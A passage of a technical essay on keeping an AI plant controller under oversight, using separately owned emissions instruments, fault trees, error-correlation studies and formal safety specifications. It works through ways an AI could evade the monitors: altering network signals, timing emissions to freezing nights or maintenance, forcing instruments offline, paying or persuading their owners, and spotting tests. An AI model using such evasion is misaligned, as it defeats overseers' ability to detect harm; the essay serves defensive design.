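Vaid studied programmers, so applying the result to monitors is a guess. But if monitors from three companies read the same log of past verdicts, an early mistake in that log could lead all three to accept a certain kind of misconduct. The owners should keep separate logs, just as they withhold their readings from each other until all three have committed to a figure.

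### Shared error and coordinated deception

Two monitors might approve the same misconduct because both misjudge it, or because both recognise it and cover for the agent. The studies of judges and forecasters are about honest mistakes that models share. The models answered separately and had no obvious incentive to answer wrongly. Vaid's agents broke a rule they had been given, but each copied a trick to pass its own test, and the experiments don't show that they planned together to deceive anyone.

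The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real incident in which agents used exploits that other agents had suggested on a shared message board. It is unclear how strongly the behaviour spread, because the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

None of this research measures how often monitors would coordinate to deceive the people who rely on them. High error overlap on a test isn't evidence of such coordination, and low overlap can't rule it out, because monitors that meant to protect an agent could answer every test question honestly and agree on a lie only when it mattered.

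### Choosing models by their errors

An owner can choose models by how much their answers overlap. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) did this for forecasts, testing 101 ways of dividing five forecasts per question among five models. The best division gave two forecasts to a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the score the most, by 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, although Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other. The exact gains are uncertain because Aitchison and colleagues chose the best division on the same 113 questions they used to score it.

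The overlap that matters between monitors is how often they make errors on the same cases, and measuring it takes many cases with known answers. If two monitors are each right on 90 of 100 cases, each makes ten errors, and they would share one on average if their errors were independent. Two or three shared errors could easily be chance. A thousand cases would give a clearer answer, and they should include staged tampering of the kind the owner fears.

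The average correlation can also be low even when a group of models fails together. When Hossain and colleagues simulated such a group, the average correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 while the majority's decisions became less reliable. The owner should therefore also check which models fail on the same cases. In the formulas k + 1 and 2k + 1, models whose errors overlap heavily should count as one instrument.

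At least one reading should not depend on an AI model. B's mass balance qualifies if the regulator computes it by fixed arithmetic that an inspector can check by hand. Human judgement is the next best option. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people is worth four to six independent votes, about twice the figure for the nine models. But Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that human and AI forecasting errors also tend to go in the same direction. Asking the AI to focus on factors others may have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it.

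A weaker but different model can still be worth adding if one model's disagreement is enough to start an investigation, whereas in a vote the similar models would outnumber it. But it will cause more false alarms, since the small models in Hossain and colleagues' comparison were right only about two-thirds of the time.

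## Testing whether the instruments are really independent

A specification can forbid instruments A, B and C from sharing parts, software or staff, but installers may still build something different. Before anyone treats the instruments as independent, an inspector has to check the plant as built for anything that could affect more than one of them. The owners have to keep checking once the AI system is in control.

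### Tracing what each reading relies on

For each instrument, the inspector lists everything that could change the figure it reports: sensors, cables, power supplies, software, reference gases and people with keys. The inspector then lists what each of these depends on in turn, such as the switch a cable plugs into. Anything listed for two instruments is a possible common-mode influence.

Suppose the inspector does this shortly before the AI system takes over. B's feed meters were supposed to sign their data inside their own housings, but the signing electronics didn't fit. The installers put the electronics in a sealed cabinet 200 metres away and sent the raw signals there over the plant network, which the AI system runs. A's contractor did the same with its gas-flow signal. The university saved money by taking the wind speed from the plant's own gauge.

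| What the reading relies on | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sensor | Electrochemical cell | Weighing equipment | Optical sensor |
| Other figure in the calculation | Gas flow | Material retained | Wind speed |
| Power | Plant mains and battery | Generator | Supply from outside |
| Unsigned data that cross the plant network | Gas flow | Feed weights | Wind speed |

The network appears three times. Whoever controls it can change the raw signals before the owners sign them, so the owners would be putting valid signatures on false figures.

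Engineers draw this as a *fault tree*. They put the unwanted event at the top, here "all three readings are false", and work down to the basic events that could cause it. Let a, b and c stand for somebody altering the gas in A's probe, B's feed meters and C's optics, and let n stand for somebody altering signals on the network. With "or" written as a plus sign and "and" as multiplication,

all three false = (a + n)(b + n)(c + n) = abc + n.

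The expression simplifies because n alone causes the top event, so a combination such as abn adds nothing. Each remaining term is a *minimal cut set*, a group of events that together cause the top event but would not if any one were missing. The first set has three events, but the second has only one, so a single event can falsify every reading and the design has to change.

If the university installs its own wind gauge, the expression becomes abc + nc, so an adversary needs at least two separate events to avoid detection. However, voting can still single out the wrong reading as false. For the top event "two readings are false and outvote the third", n is still a cut set of size one, because an adversary who controls the network can make A and B agree on any figure. To prevent this, the signing electronics have to move back to the sensors.

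A fault tree contains only the causes that somebody thought of. *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2021), a draft from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry body, suggests finding more causes in digital systems by grouping components into "relationship sets" whose members share functions, data flows, a location or a procedure. At the chimney, everything that one technician services under one set of instructions would form such a set, even if no cable connects the parts.

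Long lists of differences can also mislead, because one choice often settles several others. *Optimal Selection of Diversity Types for Safety-Critical Computer Systems* (Kharchenko, Nikitina and Vilkomir, 2014) describes an illustrative system with seven design choices, including the chip technology, the chip maker and the programming language. If designers could make each choice freely, there would be 54,000 combinations, but only 374 are feasible because a maker's chips come with particular technologies and tools. Seven differences between two such systems may therefore result from only one or two decisions.

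### Common-cause analysis in civil aviation

Regulators require the makers of large passenger aircraft to show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. A fault tree alone can't show this, because two components on separate branches may sit under the same leaking pipe. ARP4761A (SAE International, revised 2023), a guideline the industry uses for safety assessments, therefore describes three common-cause analyses.

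| Analysis | What the engineers do | Equivalent at the chimney |
|---|---|---|
| Particular risks | Take one outside event, such as lightning, fire or a burst tyre, and trace everything it could damage | Trace a fire on the stack platform or a surge in the mains |
| Zonal safety | Go through the aircraft compartment by compartment, looking for equipment that could disturb its neighbours and for likely maintenance mistakes | Walk through the feed hall and follow each cable by hand |
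| Common mode | Take each "and" in the fault tree and check that the events it joins really are independent | Ask what could falsify both A and B, from a shared part to a shared technician |

The zonal walk is the check most likely to find the 200 metres of cable, because it is done on the equipment in place. Drawings would still show the electronics inside the meters.

These analyses cover accidents and mistakes, and aviation deals with deliberate interference under separate security standards. For an AI system, an inspector should ask at every step whether the system could cause the event. It can't cause lightning, but if it controls the circuit breakers, it might be able to produce something close to a power surge.

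### Estimating the causes nobody found

Some shared causes will escape every search. The *beta-factor model*, which nuclear engineers developed in the 1970s, allows for them with one number. Let Q be the chance that something corrupts a given instrument during a year, and let β be the fraction of such corruptions that strike all the instruments at once. For three instruments,

P(all three) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]³.

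If Q is 1% and the instruments are fully independent, β is zero and the chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.01³, or 10⁻⁶. If the shared fraction β is 5%, the first term is 5 × 10⁻⁴ and the second is less than 10⁻⁶, so the joint failure is about 500 times as likely.

Adding a fourth instrument would reduce the second term about a hundredfold but leave the total almost unchanged, while halving β would halve the total. To reduce the shared term to 10⁻⁶, the owners would have to lower β to 0.01%, so that only one corruption in 10,000 affected every instrument.

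No single plant can measure β, the fraction of corruptions that share a common cause. If each of three instruments has a 1% chance of being corrupted in a given year, there will be about one corruption every 33 years, and it would take hundreds to distinguish a β of 5% from a β of 1%. Engineers therefore take β from the records of similar equipment or from checklists. Values between 1% and 10% are common for sensors.

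Watching for joint failures directly takes even longer. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) give the standard figures in *Modelling software design diversity*. To be 99% confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in a thousand, one has to see about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure. If each hourly comparison counts as a demand, that takes about six months. By the same arithmetic, showing that joint failures occur in no more than one hour in a million would take 525 years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required reliability is that high.

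These figures suit accidents better than an adversary, who looks for the weakest link. Training could have the same effect without any intention to deceive. Suppose an AI system stumbles on 100 methods of corrupting readings, five of which are shared, meaning they corrupt all three instruments alike. Suppose the comparator catches each of the other 95 with a probability of 95% per round, and training discards any method that sets off an alarm. After one round, about five unshared methods remain alongside the five shared ones. After two rounds, the shared methods outnumber the others by about 20 to 1. Discarding the methods that the comparator caught has raised β from 5% to about 95%.

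So β is useful for comparing how well designs withstand accidental failures. When the threat is an AI system, the cut sets matter more, and the owners should ask which cut set the system could most easily bring about with the controls it has.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Every instrument at the chimney contains software, and the case for separate owners depends on the assumption that separate teams make different mistakes. Software engineers made the same assumption about *N-version programming*, in which several teams each write a program to the same specification and a vote among the outputs overrides an error in any single program.

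*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that testing wouldn't remove the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million random cases and compared 241 output values per case with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

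Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 if their failures had been independent, by the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the cases. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Californian program also failed on every one of those cases. Given how often each failed, the expected number of shared failures by chance was less than one.

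Many of the common mistakes were subtle. A program can check whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle between them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot one of these possibilities. Two programs with this mistake failed 231 and 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Four other students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases. Yet this mistake made programs fail together on only eight cases. Counting mistakes of the same kind is therefore not enough to predict joint failures.

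The experiment's strongest critics were Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They said that the students who wrote the programs had followed a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the task was small. In the critics' own six-program experiment, the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

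Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that independence is a property of failures rather than faults, because quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They added that the critics hadn't published the failure data needed to test for independence. The 27 programs also failed less often than those in the critics' earlier experiments, where rates were reported. A NASA study of 20 programs, with one of the critics on its team, had also rejected independence.

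The reply is convincing on independence, but the critics had a point about process. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) describes a later experiment with stricter rules for answering teams' questions and much more testing. It produced fewer similar faults, and an average group of three programs failed about 13 times less often than a single one. Voting had also helped in the original experiment. The average three-program system was about ten times as reliable as the average program, according to Littlewood and colleagues, although some of these systems were worse than some single programs.

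Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment forty years later in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), with AI agents in place of the students. They used the original specification, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs they asked for, 48 passed the acceptance test.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
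| Failures of the worst program, per million cases | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Cases on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Such cases expected under independence | about 127 | about 115 |

Many of the agents' programs drew the circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle containing them, which is not always the same circle. The mistake appeared across languages and vendors. Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131, but more than half of the failures came from one bad program. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting that program.

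A specification that leaves something open can mislead every team at once, and testing may not catch the resulting faults. In a German experiment on reactor protection that Bishop reviews, 12 of 104 faults came from the specification, as did 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. At the chimney, if the permit doesn't say whether emissions during start-up count, all three owners might leave them out.

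### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail together even if the teams work in complete isolation. Their explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs teams might write that would fail on input x. Two programs picked at random fail independently on any given x, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs, this becomes

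P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E stands for the average and Var for the variance. The first term is what independence would give. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is hardly ever true.

The same reasoning applies to instruments if x stands for the conditions in a given hour. Suppose it freezes in a tenth of all hours, and two instruments each have a 10% chance of reading false in a freezing hour and no chance in any other. Each is false in 1% of all hours, so if they were independent, both would be false in one hour in 10,000. Instead, both are false in 1% of freezing hours (10% × 10%), which is one in 1,000 of all hours. Neither instrument affects the other, but a false reading from one occurs only when it is freezing, so it raises the chance that the other is false from 1% to 10%.

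Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that have to use different methods. What is hard for one method may be easy for another, so each method has its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

The covariance, unlike the variance, can be negative. If the second instrument fails only in a different tenth of all hours, say the hottest, the two are never false together, which is better than independence. It therefore makes sense to choose instruments by the conditions in which they fail. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that the Eckhardt–Lee result is still the worst case when the covariance is positive. This is because θ₁θ₂ can never exceed the average of θ₁² and θ₂², so a pair that mixes two methods is no more likely to be false together than the average of the two same-method pairs.

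Neither model gives a figure for a particular plant, because estimating θ would take many independently built instruments. Both also assume that conditions arise regardless of what the instruments do, but an AI controller can choose some of those conditions. For example, it could learn to burn the dirtiest fuel on freezing nights, when the chance that both readings are false is 1% rather than 0.1%.

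Joint failures can also come from the way programs report their results. Bishop describes programs that answer "yes" if any one of several conditions holds. An error in one condition is visible only when all the others are false, because otherwise the answer is "yes" anyway. Suppose the others are all false 5% of the time and two programs each get the remaining condition wrong 1% of the time, independently. Their visible failures then coincide 20 times as often as independence predicts, because the same inputs expose both errors. The owners at the chimney would create this problem if they reported only whether emissions were over the limit. They should report the figure in kg/h, so that errors are visible in every hour.

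### Tests with the plant running

*Mitigating potential deviations*, guidance on self-driving vehicles by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, advises designers to base their estimates on measured correlations between failures where they can, and not to assume independence. The owners at the chimney can collect such measurements in three ways.

One test is to introduce a known false reading. The contractor feeds diluted gas to instrument A so that it reads 25 kg/h too low for an hour. With the uncertainties agreed for A and B, the comparator should catch an error of that size more than 99.9% of the time. Before the test, the team puts its date and size in a sealed record so that nobody can later pass off real tampering as a test. The team should pick an hour with low emissions, in case the AI system acts on the false reading.

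In each test, the team should check that the alarm sounds and that B and C don't move. If B drops when the contractor has altered only A, B's figure depends on A somewhere. If the alarm sounds in 59 such tests in a row, the owners can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of errors like these. At one test a week, that takes a little over a year.

This test can miss any corruption that the team didn't think of, and altering one instrument can't reveal a cause that alters all three. An outside team should also try to falsify two or three readings together, using only the controls and network access that the AI system has. If the outside team fails, that is weak evidence that the instruments are independent, since the AI system has far more time to try.

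The second test is to change the true quantity without warning. In 20 hours picked at random, inspectors add enough weighed material to the feed to raise emissions by 20 kg/h, and they compare the readings with those from 20 ordinary hours. All three readings should rise by about 20 kg/h. Even for C, the least precise instrument, random error in the comparison is only about 2 kg/h. If an instrument doesn't respond, it is broken or somebody is filling in its figures from a prediction. The material has to enter ahead of B's meters, because gas released into the stack would raise the readings from A and C but not B, even if B were working properly.

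An AI system that tampers only when emissions are over the limit would pass this test at 80 kg/h. Some tests should therefore raise emissions to the limit or briefly past it, which only the regulator can authorise. Evidence from software also supports testing at the extremes. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that 12 AI models had written for 224 problems. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain, compared with 72% on inputs at the edge of the allowed range. The AI system may also recognise the test, as Volkswagen's cars did, so the added material should look like an ordinary delivery.

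The third way is to check whether the instruments' errors are correlated. Nobody can measure the errors directly without knowing the true hourly emissions, but the differences between readings contain some of the same information. From their stated uncertainties, A and B should have random errors with standard deviations of 2 and 4 kg/h. If the errors are independent, the difference A − B has a variance of 2² + 4² = 20. Suppose the owners measure a variance of only 8, which means A and B agree more closely than expected. The variance of a difference falls by twice the covariance of the errors, so the covariance is (20 − 8)/2 = 6, and the correlation is 6/(2 × 4) = 0.75. About 50 independent hourly readings are enough to detect a gap this large. Overstated uncertainties would produce the same gap, so the owners should recalibrate both instruments before they conclude that the errors have a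 shared cause.

The owners should do this calculation separately for freezing hours, start-ups and high loads, because a yearly average can hide a correlation that exists only in a few conditions. An error that all three readings share equally still cancels out, so detecting it requires an outside measurement, such as one taken by a team that visits unannounced with its own equipment.

In any test, someone should investigate every disagreement by examining all three instruments, not just the one that differed from the other two. In one software project that Bishop reviews, researchers examined all three programs after any discrepancy and found 31 of 33 faults. Two other experiments counted a fault as found only if a majority vote identified it, and their counts were 18 of 27 and 123 of 270. The experiments used different programs, so the procedure may explain only part of the gap.

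### When to repeat the tests

A test result applies to the instrument as it was on the day of the test. Littlewood and colleagues recommend a cautious rule for software, which is to treat the program as new after any change and count only the failure-free operation since then. If an owner updates an instrument's software every month, the count never gets past about 730 hours. The owner can then be 99% confident only that the instrument fails in less than about 0.6% of hours, however many years it has been running. Fewer updates would allow a stronger claim, but an owner shouldn't delay a security fix to get one.

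| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New software in one instrument | Known false readings on that instrument, and the count of failure-free hours |
| New part or supplier | The dependency trace, down to the circuit boards, and calibration |
| Work on the plant's network, power or pipes | The walk through the plant, the fault tree, and an unannounced change in emissions |
| New version of the AI system, or new controls for it | Everything, including the outside team's attempt to falsify all three readings |
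| No reported change for a year | The full dependency trace |

The owners repeat the trace every year because suppliers replace chips, merge with competitors and move to new update servers, and may not tell their customers. Two instruments that had nothing in common when the owners bought them may have the same model of circuit board after a routine repair. The contracts should require each supplier to report such changes, and the owners should stagger software updates as well as maintenance.

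## Writing the requirement into a formal safety specification

Tests can reveal a way for the AI system to falsify a reading, but they can't show there is none, because nobody can try every sequence of actions. A proof can cover every sequence, at least within a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues say the world model should include every effect of the AI system that matters to the safety specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. At the chimney, those effects include whatever the AI system does to the instruments.

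Causal graphs and non-interference, an idea from computer security, are established tools that can express the requirement. Applying them together to separately owned instruments is a synthesis, not an existing standard.

### What the world model has to contain

In a causal graph, an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first can directly change the second. The graph for the chimney needs at least these parts.

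| Part of the model | At the chimney | How the AI may affect it |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity | Pollutant leaving the plant by any route, in kg/h | By running the plant |
| Local conditions at each sensor | Gas in A's probe, material on B's scales, the light path at C | Only by running the plant |
| Each instrument | Calibration, software, keys and data link | Not at all |
| Each owner | Repairs, approvals and signatures | Not at all |
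| Outside conditions | Weather, satellite time, power from outside the plant | Not at all |

A *policy* is a rule the AI uses to choose its actions based on what it observes. The *permitted* policies are all those it could follow with its controls and connections. The proof has to cover every permitted policy, including those no sensible system would choose, so it doesn't depend on knowing what the AI is trying to do.

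A *bypass* is a way for the AI's actions to change a reading without a matching change in emissions. The central condition is that, under every permitted policy, bypasses can change readings from at most k owners' instruments.

To write this in symbols, let q be the emissions that policy π produces, and let Rᵢ(π) be the reading that owner i signs. Let Rᵢ*(q) be what the same instrument would have read at those emissions, in the same weather, if the AI had left it alone. Then for every permitted policy,

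|Rᵢ(π) − Rᵢ*(q)| ≤ δᵢ for all but at most k owners.

The allowance δᵢ is included because no real instrument is perfectly immune. For instance, wetter fuel might put enough steam in the plume to shift C by 1 kg/h.

The condition gives the expected result in the earlier cases. When the AI opens the air valve, only A's reading changes, so the plant satisfies the condition with k = 1. When the AI sends gas out through the vent, A and C both read too low, and the condition fails. It also fails if the AI can alter all three raw signals on the plant network.

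The count of affected owners has to cover the same period that the comparator uses. An AI that alters A in the morning and B in the afternoon affects only one owner in any hour, but two in the daily averages.

### How graphs and non-interference express the condition

To find possible bypasses, an engineer deletes the emissions from the graph and lists the paths that still lead from the AI's actions to a reading. The owners should remove some of these paths, such as one from the plant network to A's software.

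Other paths are harmless because the changes along them cancel, which the graph alone can't show. For example, the AI sets the fan speed, which changes both the flow of gas and the concentration of pollutant in it. A reports 140 kg/h when the flow is 200,000 cubic metres an hour with 700 milligrams of pollutant per cubic metre, and it reports the same at twice the flow and half the concentration. B subtracts the pollutant retained from the pollutant entering, so it gives 140 kg/h both when 200 kg/h enters and 60 is retained and when 180 enters and 40 is retained.

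Non-interference can express the requirement formally. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined it in 1982 for computers that hold secrets. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. At the chimney, the AI is the first group and the readings are what the second group sees.

This requirement is too strict as stated, because the readings should change when the AI changes the emissions. The specification should therefore require only that, for any two permitted policies that produce the same emissions, the readings differ by at most δᵢ. Changing the fan speed passes this test, but opening the air valve does not.

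The test compares two runs of the plant, only one of which ever happens, so no log can prove that the condition holds. The owners can stage a few comparisons by keeping emissions steady while someone works every valve through its full range, but only a proof can cover every pair of runs. The specification language for such a proof has to handle "what if" questions. Ammann wants ARIA's tools to do this, for example by limiting the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the AI did nothing.

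Software is the easiest part to prove correct. Ammann points to seL4, the formally verified core of an operating system, which held up when testers attacked real systems that used it, including a helicopter with people on board. An instrument could run on such a core, with a proof that no message from the plant network can change the figure it signs. That proof would not cover physical parts like the sampling pipe, which have no source code.

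### From readings to a limit on emissions

An instrument stuck at 90 kg/h satisfies the central condition, because the AI can't change its reading. The specification must therefore also require that each instrument is accurate when the AI leaves it alone.

Suppose the agreed uncertainties of 4, 8 and 12 kg/h are hard limits, at most one of the three readings is false, and δᵢ is small enough to ignore. The median can't be lower than both genuine readings, so it is at most 12 kg/h below the true value. A gatekeeper that keeps the median at or below 88 kg/h therefore keeps emissions at or below 100 kg/h. This guarantee covers what leaves the chimney, as Dalrymple asked, and not only what an analyser reads.

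Because the permit sets only an upper limit, the gatekeeper could use the highest reading instead. With one false reading, the highest of the three is at most 8 kg/h too low, so the plant could run until that reading reached 92 kg/h. With two false readings, the rule still works if the limit on the highest reading is lowered to 88 kg/h. The drawback is that one instrument reading too high, through a fault or malice, is enough to make the plant cut production.

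### Adding maintenance

The bounds of k + 1 owners for detection and 2k + 1 for identification assume that every instrument is working. If one may be offline, the remaining owners must still meet those bounds, so the plant needs k + 2 owners for detection and 2k + 2 for identification. For k = 1, that means three owners for detection and four for identification.

| Owners | What they can do about one false reading | The same with one instrument offline |
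|---|---|---|
| 2 | Detect it | Nothing, because there is no second reading to compare |
| 3 | Identify it | Detect it |
| 4 | Identify it | Identify it |

The chimney has three instruments, A, B and C, each with a separate owner. Suppose A is offline for calibration, B reads 84 kg/h and C reads 110 kg/h. One of these readings is false, but nobody can tell which from the readings alone. The gatekeeper should act on the higher figure and reduce emissions until A is back online. If this happens often, the lost production may cost more than a fourth instrument, such as a fence monitor owned by the neighbouring town.

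An instrument blocked by fog also counts as offline. If fog hides the plume from C, A's contractor should postpone any work that can wait, because taking A offline would leave only B. A plant needs 2k + 3 owners to identify a false reading even with two instruments offline.

### Telling repair from tampering

Four rules let the comparator tell repairs from tampering by the records of the work, so that nobody has to judge a technician's motives.

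| Rule | What the comparator checks |
|---|---|
| Only the owner acts | The owner's key signed the record of the work, and the seals match it |
| The owner announces the work | A signed notice arrived beforehand with the times, the parts and the expected change in the reading |
| No two owners work at once | Every other instrument was in service when the work began |
| The instrument passes a trial before it counts again | Its readings agreed with the others over an agreed period |

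The comparator should treat any change that breaks a rule as tampering. A contractor who forgets to send the notice will cause a false alarm, but that does much less harm than a loophole for undeclared repairs would.

During the trial, the instrument's readings don't yet count. Suppose an ageing cell made A read 6 kg/h below B, and the contractor announced that a new cell would raise A's reading by 6 kg/h. If A rises by 15 kg/h, something else has changed. The trial should include some hours of high emissions, because an altered instrument might misread only near the limit. The owner mustn't adjust the instrument to make it pass.

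If A fails the trial, an outside team should examine all three instruments, as after any other disagreement. A technician can follow every rule and still tamper with an instrument during an authorised repair. If the trial misses the tampering, that instrument's owner counts towards k.

Longer trials catch more, but they leave the plant short an instrument for longer. If each of the three instruments needs five hours of work a month, one of the three is offline about 2% of the time. Adding a 24-hour trial after each job raises this to about 12%. An AI that knew those hours could save its dirtiest fuel for them, so the owners should announce work to each other and the comparator but not to the AI.

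### Work orders, payments and persuasion

An AI system can also affect a reading through people. In the graph, this is a path from the AI to an owner, then to the instrument, and then to the reading.

Suppose the AI can write to the plant's maintenance system and reports a fault in C, so the university takes C offline to inspect it. The AI has removed a check without anyone falsifying a reading. The model should therefore treat "no reading" as one of the values a reading can take, so that forcing an instrument offline counts as a bypass. Faults that the AI can cause should also count, such as running the furnace so that soot clogs A's filter. If the AI can disable one owner's instrument while another owner is servicing an instrument, the plant needs the extra owner in this case too.

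An AI that chooses the plant's suppliers could pay A's contractor indirectly by giving it profitable work on something unrelated. The specification should therefore forbid the AI to pay the instruments' owners and also keep it from choosing suppliers with ties to them.

Persuasion is harder to block, because the owner may act in good faith. The AI could send the university a convincing analysis concluding that C reads 10% too high. If the researchers then announce a recalibration, sign the record and follow the other rules, C will read 126 kg/h when the plant emits 140 kg/h. An hourly comparison could easily miss this 14 kg/h error, because the alarm threshold is 12.6 kg/h between A and C and 14.4 kg/h between B and C.

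A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could build a model of human psychology that never underestimates what an AI can talk people into. For the instruments, it may be best to have the model assume that an owner who receives any message from the AI might do anything at all. This is crude, but it can't underestimate the AI's persuasiveness, and it replaces the question of how people respond to messages with the question of which owners the AI can send them to. Each owner the AI can write to counts towards k, and the proof fails if it can write to all three.

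Messages that the operator's staff pass on also count, and so does advice from the owners' own AI models if the plant's AI can influence those models. This approach wouldn't work for an AI whose job is to talk to people, but a furnace controller has no need to write to the people who measure the furnace's emissions.

### When failure rates can be multiplied

Dalrymple and colleagues remark that two components with failure rates of at most 1/n fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². Their examples are a self-driving car that detects objects by laser scanner, camera and radar, and a group of AI models that screen for malicious inputs. The remark applies only if the failures are independent, which a verifier would have to establish. Independence looks unlikely for the group of models, given how often Kohli's nine judges were wrong even when they all agreed.

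Without independence, the joint rate is only guaranteed to be at most 1/n. An AI could reach that limit by falsifying two instruments together in one hour out of every thousand. Each instrument would then fail in one hour in a thousand, and multiplying the rates would suggest one joint failure every million hours, when there would actually be one every thousand hours.

The central condition with k = 1 rules out that attack, but it doesn't make the remaining failures independent. The AI could still time its highest emissions for freezing nights, when two instruments may both misread. This isn't a bypass, because the instruments would have been just as wrong at those emissions if the AI had left them alone.

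A verifier can still multiply the rates if it uses the worst conditions and not the average ones. Let w stand for the conditions in a given hour, including the AI's actions, and let p₁(w) and p₂(w) be each instrument's chance of failing in those conditions. If nothing outside w links the failures, then

P(both fail) = Σ P(w) p₁(w) p₂(w),

and this is at most 1/n² as long as both chances are at most 1/n for every w. For two instruments that each misread in 10% of freezing hours and never otherwise, the verifier has to use that 10% and not the yearly average of 1%. The bound on joint failure is then 1% and not 0.01%, and it holds even if the AI emits heavily only on freezing nights.

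This also requires searching for shared causes that aren't in w, such as a common supplier. The beta-factor can allow for accidental causes that the search misses, but it doesn't bound what an AI might find.

### What a proof would establish and assume

A proof of the central condition would show that no permitted policy in the world model can falsify more than k owners' readings. If the instruments were also accurate, the limit on emissions would follow. The result would still depend on several assumptions.

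| Assumption | Evidence for it | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The graph includes every route to a reading | The dependency trace and an outside team's attempts to falsify readings | Nobody thought of a route |
| The AI has only the permitted controls | Separate networks and a verified gatekeeper | The AI gains access to another computer |
| The plant matches the model | Repeated inspection | The installers moved B's signing electronics 200 metres away |
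| Instruments are accurate when left alone | Calibration and unannounced changes in emissions | A bad bottle of reference gas |
| At most k owners are dishonest or mistaken | Independent pay and repeat measurements | Two owners agree on a figure |

The entry about B's electronics shows how a valid proof can be useless. A proof based on the drawings would have been correct for the plant as drawn, but not for the plant as built. Ammann lists this among ARIA's open problems, because people who didn't produce a proof need good reason to believe that it applies to the system in front of them.

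### Dickson's objection and Omohundro's reply

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argued that building powerful AI systems to provably meet human requirements is the only way to guarantee control over them. Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can model the physical world well enough for such proofs to hold there. For example, proving that a piece of DNA is harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes.

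Dickson also argued that nobody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail, and that any guarantee about a physical machine would need continuous inspection to confirm that it was the machine described in the proof. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes his example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had verified that its software would run as designed, but they had no proof that the lander would land safely.

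Steve Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had something simpler in mind. Their DNA machine would make only sequences that an authority had signed as safe, so it would not have to work out which ones are dangerous. Its hardware would delete its cryptographic keys if it sensed tampering. The proof would be about the rule the machine follows, and people would still decide which sequences to sign.

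This answers the objection about simulating bodies, but it narrows the claim, and somebody still has to model the tamper sensor, which is itself a physical device. Omohundro's example of what can go wrong is Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads certain memory cells repeatedly until nearby bits flip, changing data it has no permission to write. A proof about the software alone would not rule this out, because the attack works through the electronics. In the terms used for the chimney, it is a bypass missing from the graph. At the chimney, hardware that deletes its keys would protect the signing electronics but not the gas in the probe.

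Ammann answers that a model can be cautious without being exact. A claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody knows what the temperature will be. For the air valve, modellers can likewise assume that an AI with control of the valve can make A read anything, and count A's owner towards k, without calculating how the air and gas mix.

Such caution deals with effects of unknown size, but not with a route that is missing from the graph. Ammann also relies on a monitor that compares incoming data with the model, but the monitor could miss an unknown route that falsifies every reading. Dickson is right that inspection has to continue for as long as the plant runs. That requirement is less damaging here than for most proposals, since separate owners, seals and repeated tests already provide much of the inspection.

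In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only moves the problem to whether the world model matches reality. He would rather people list specific threats and ask whether each is a real concern. A graph of every route to a reading is also a list of threats, so for the instruments the two approaches are nearly the same. The graph would be worth drawing even if nobody attempted the proof.

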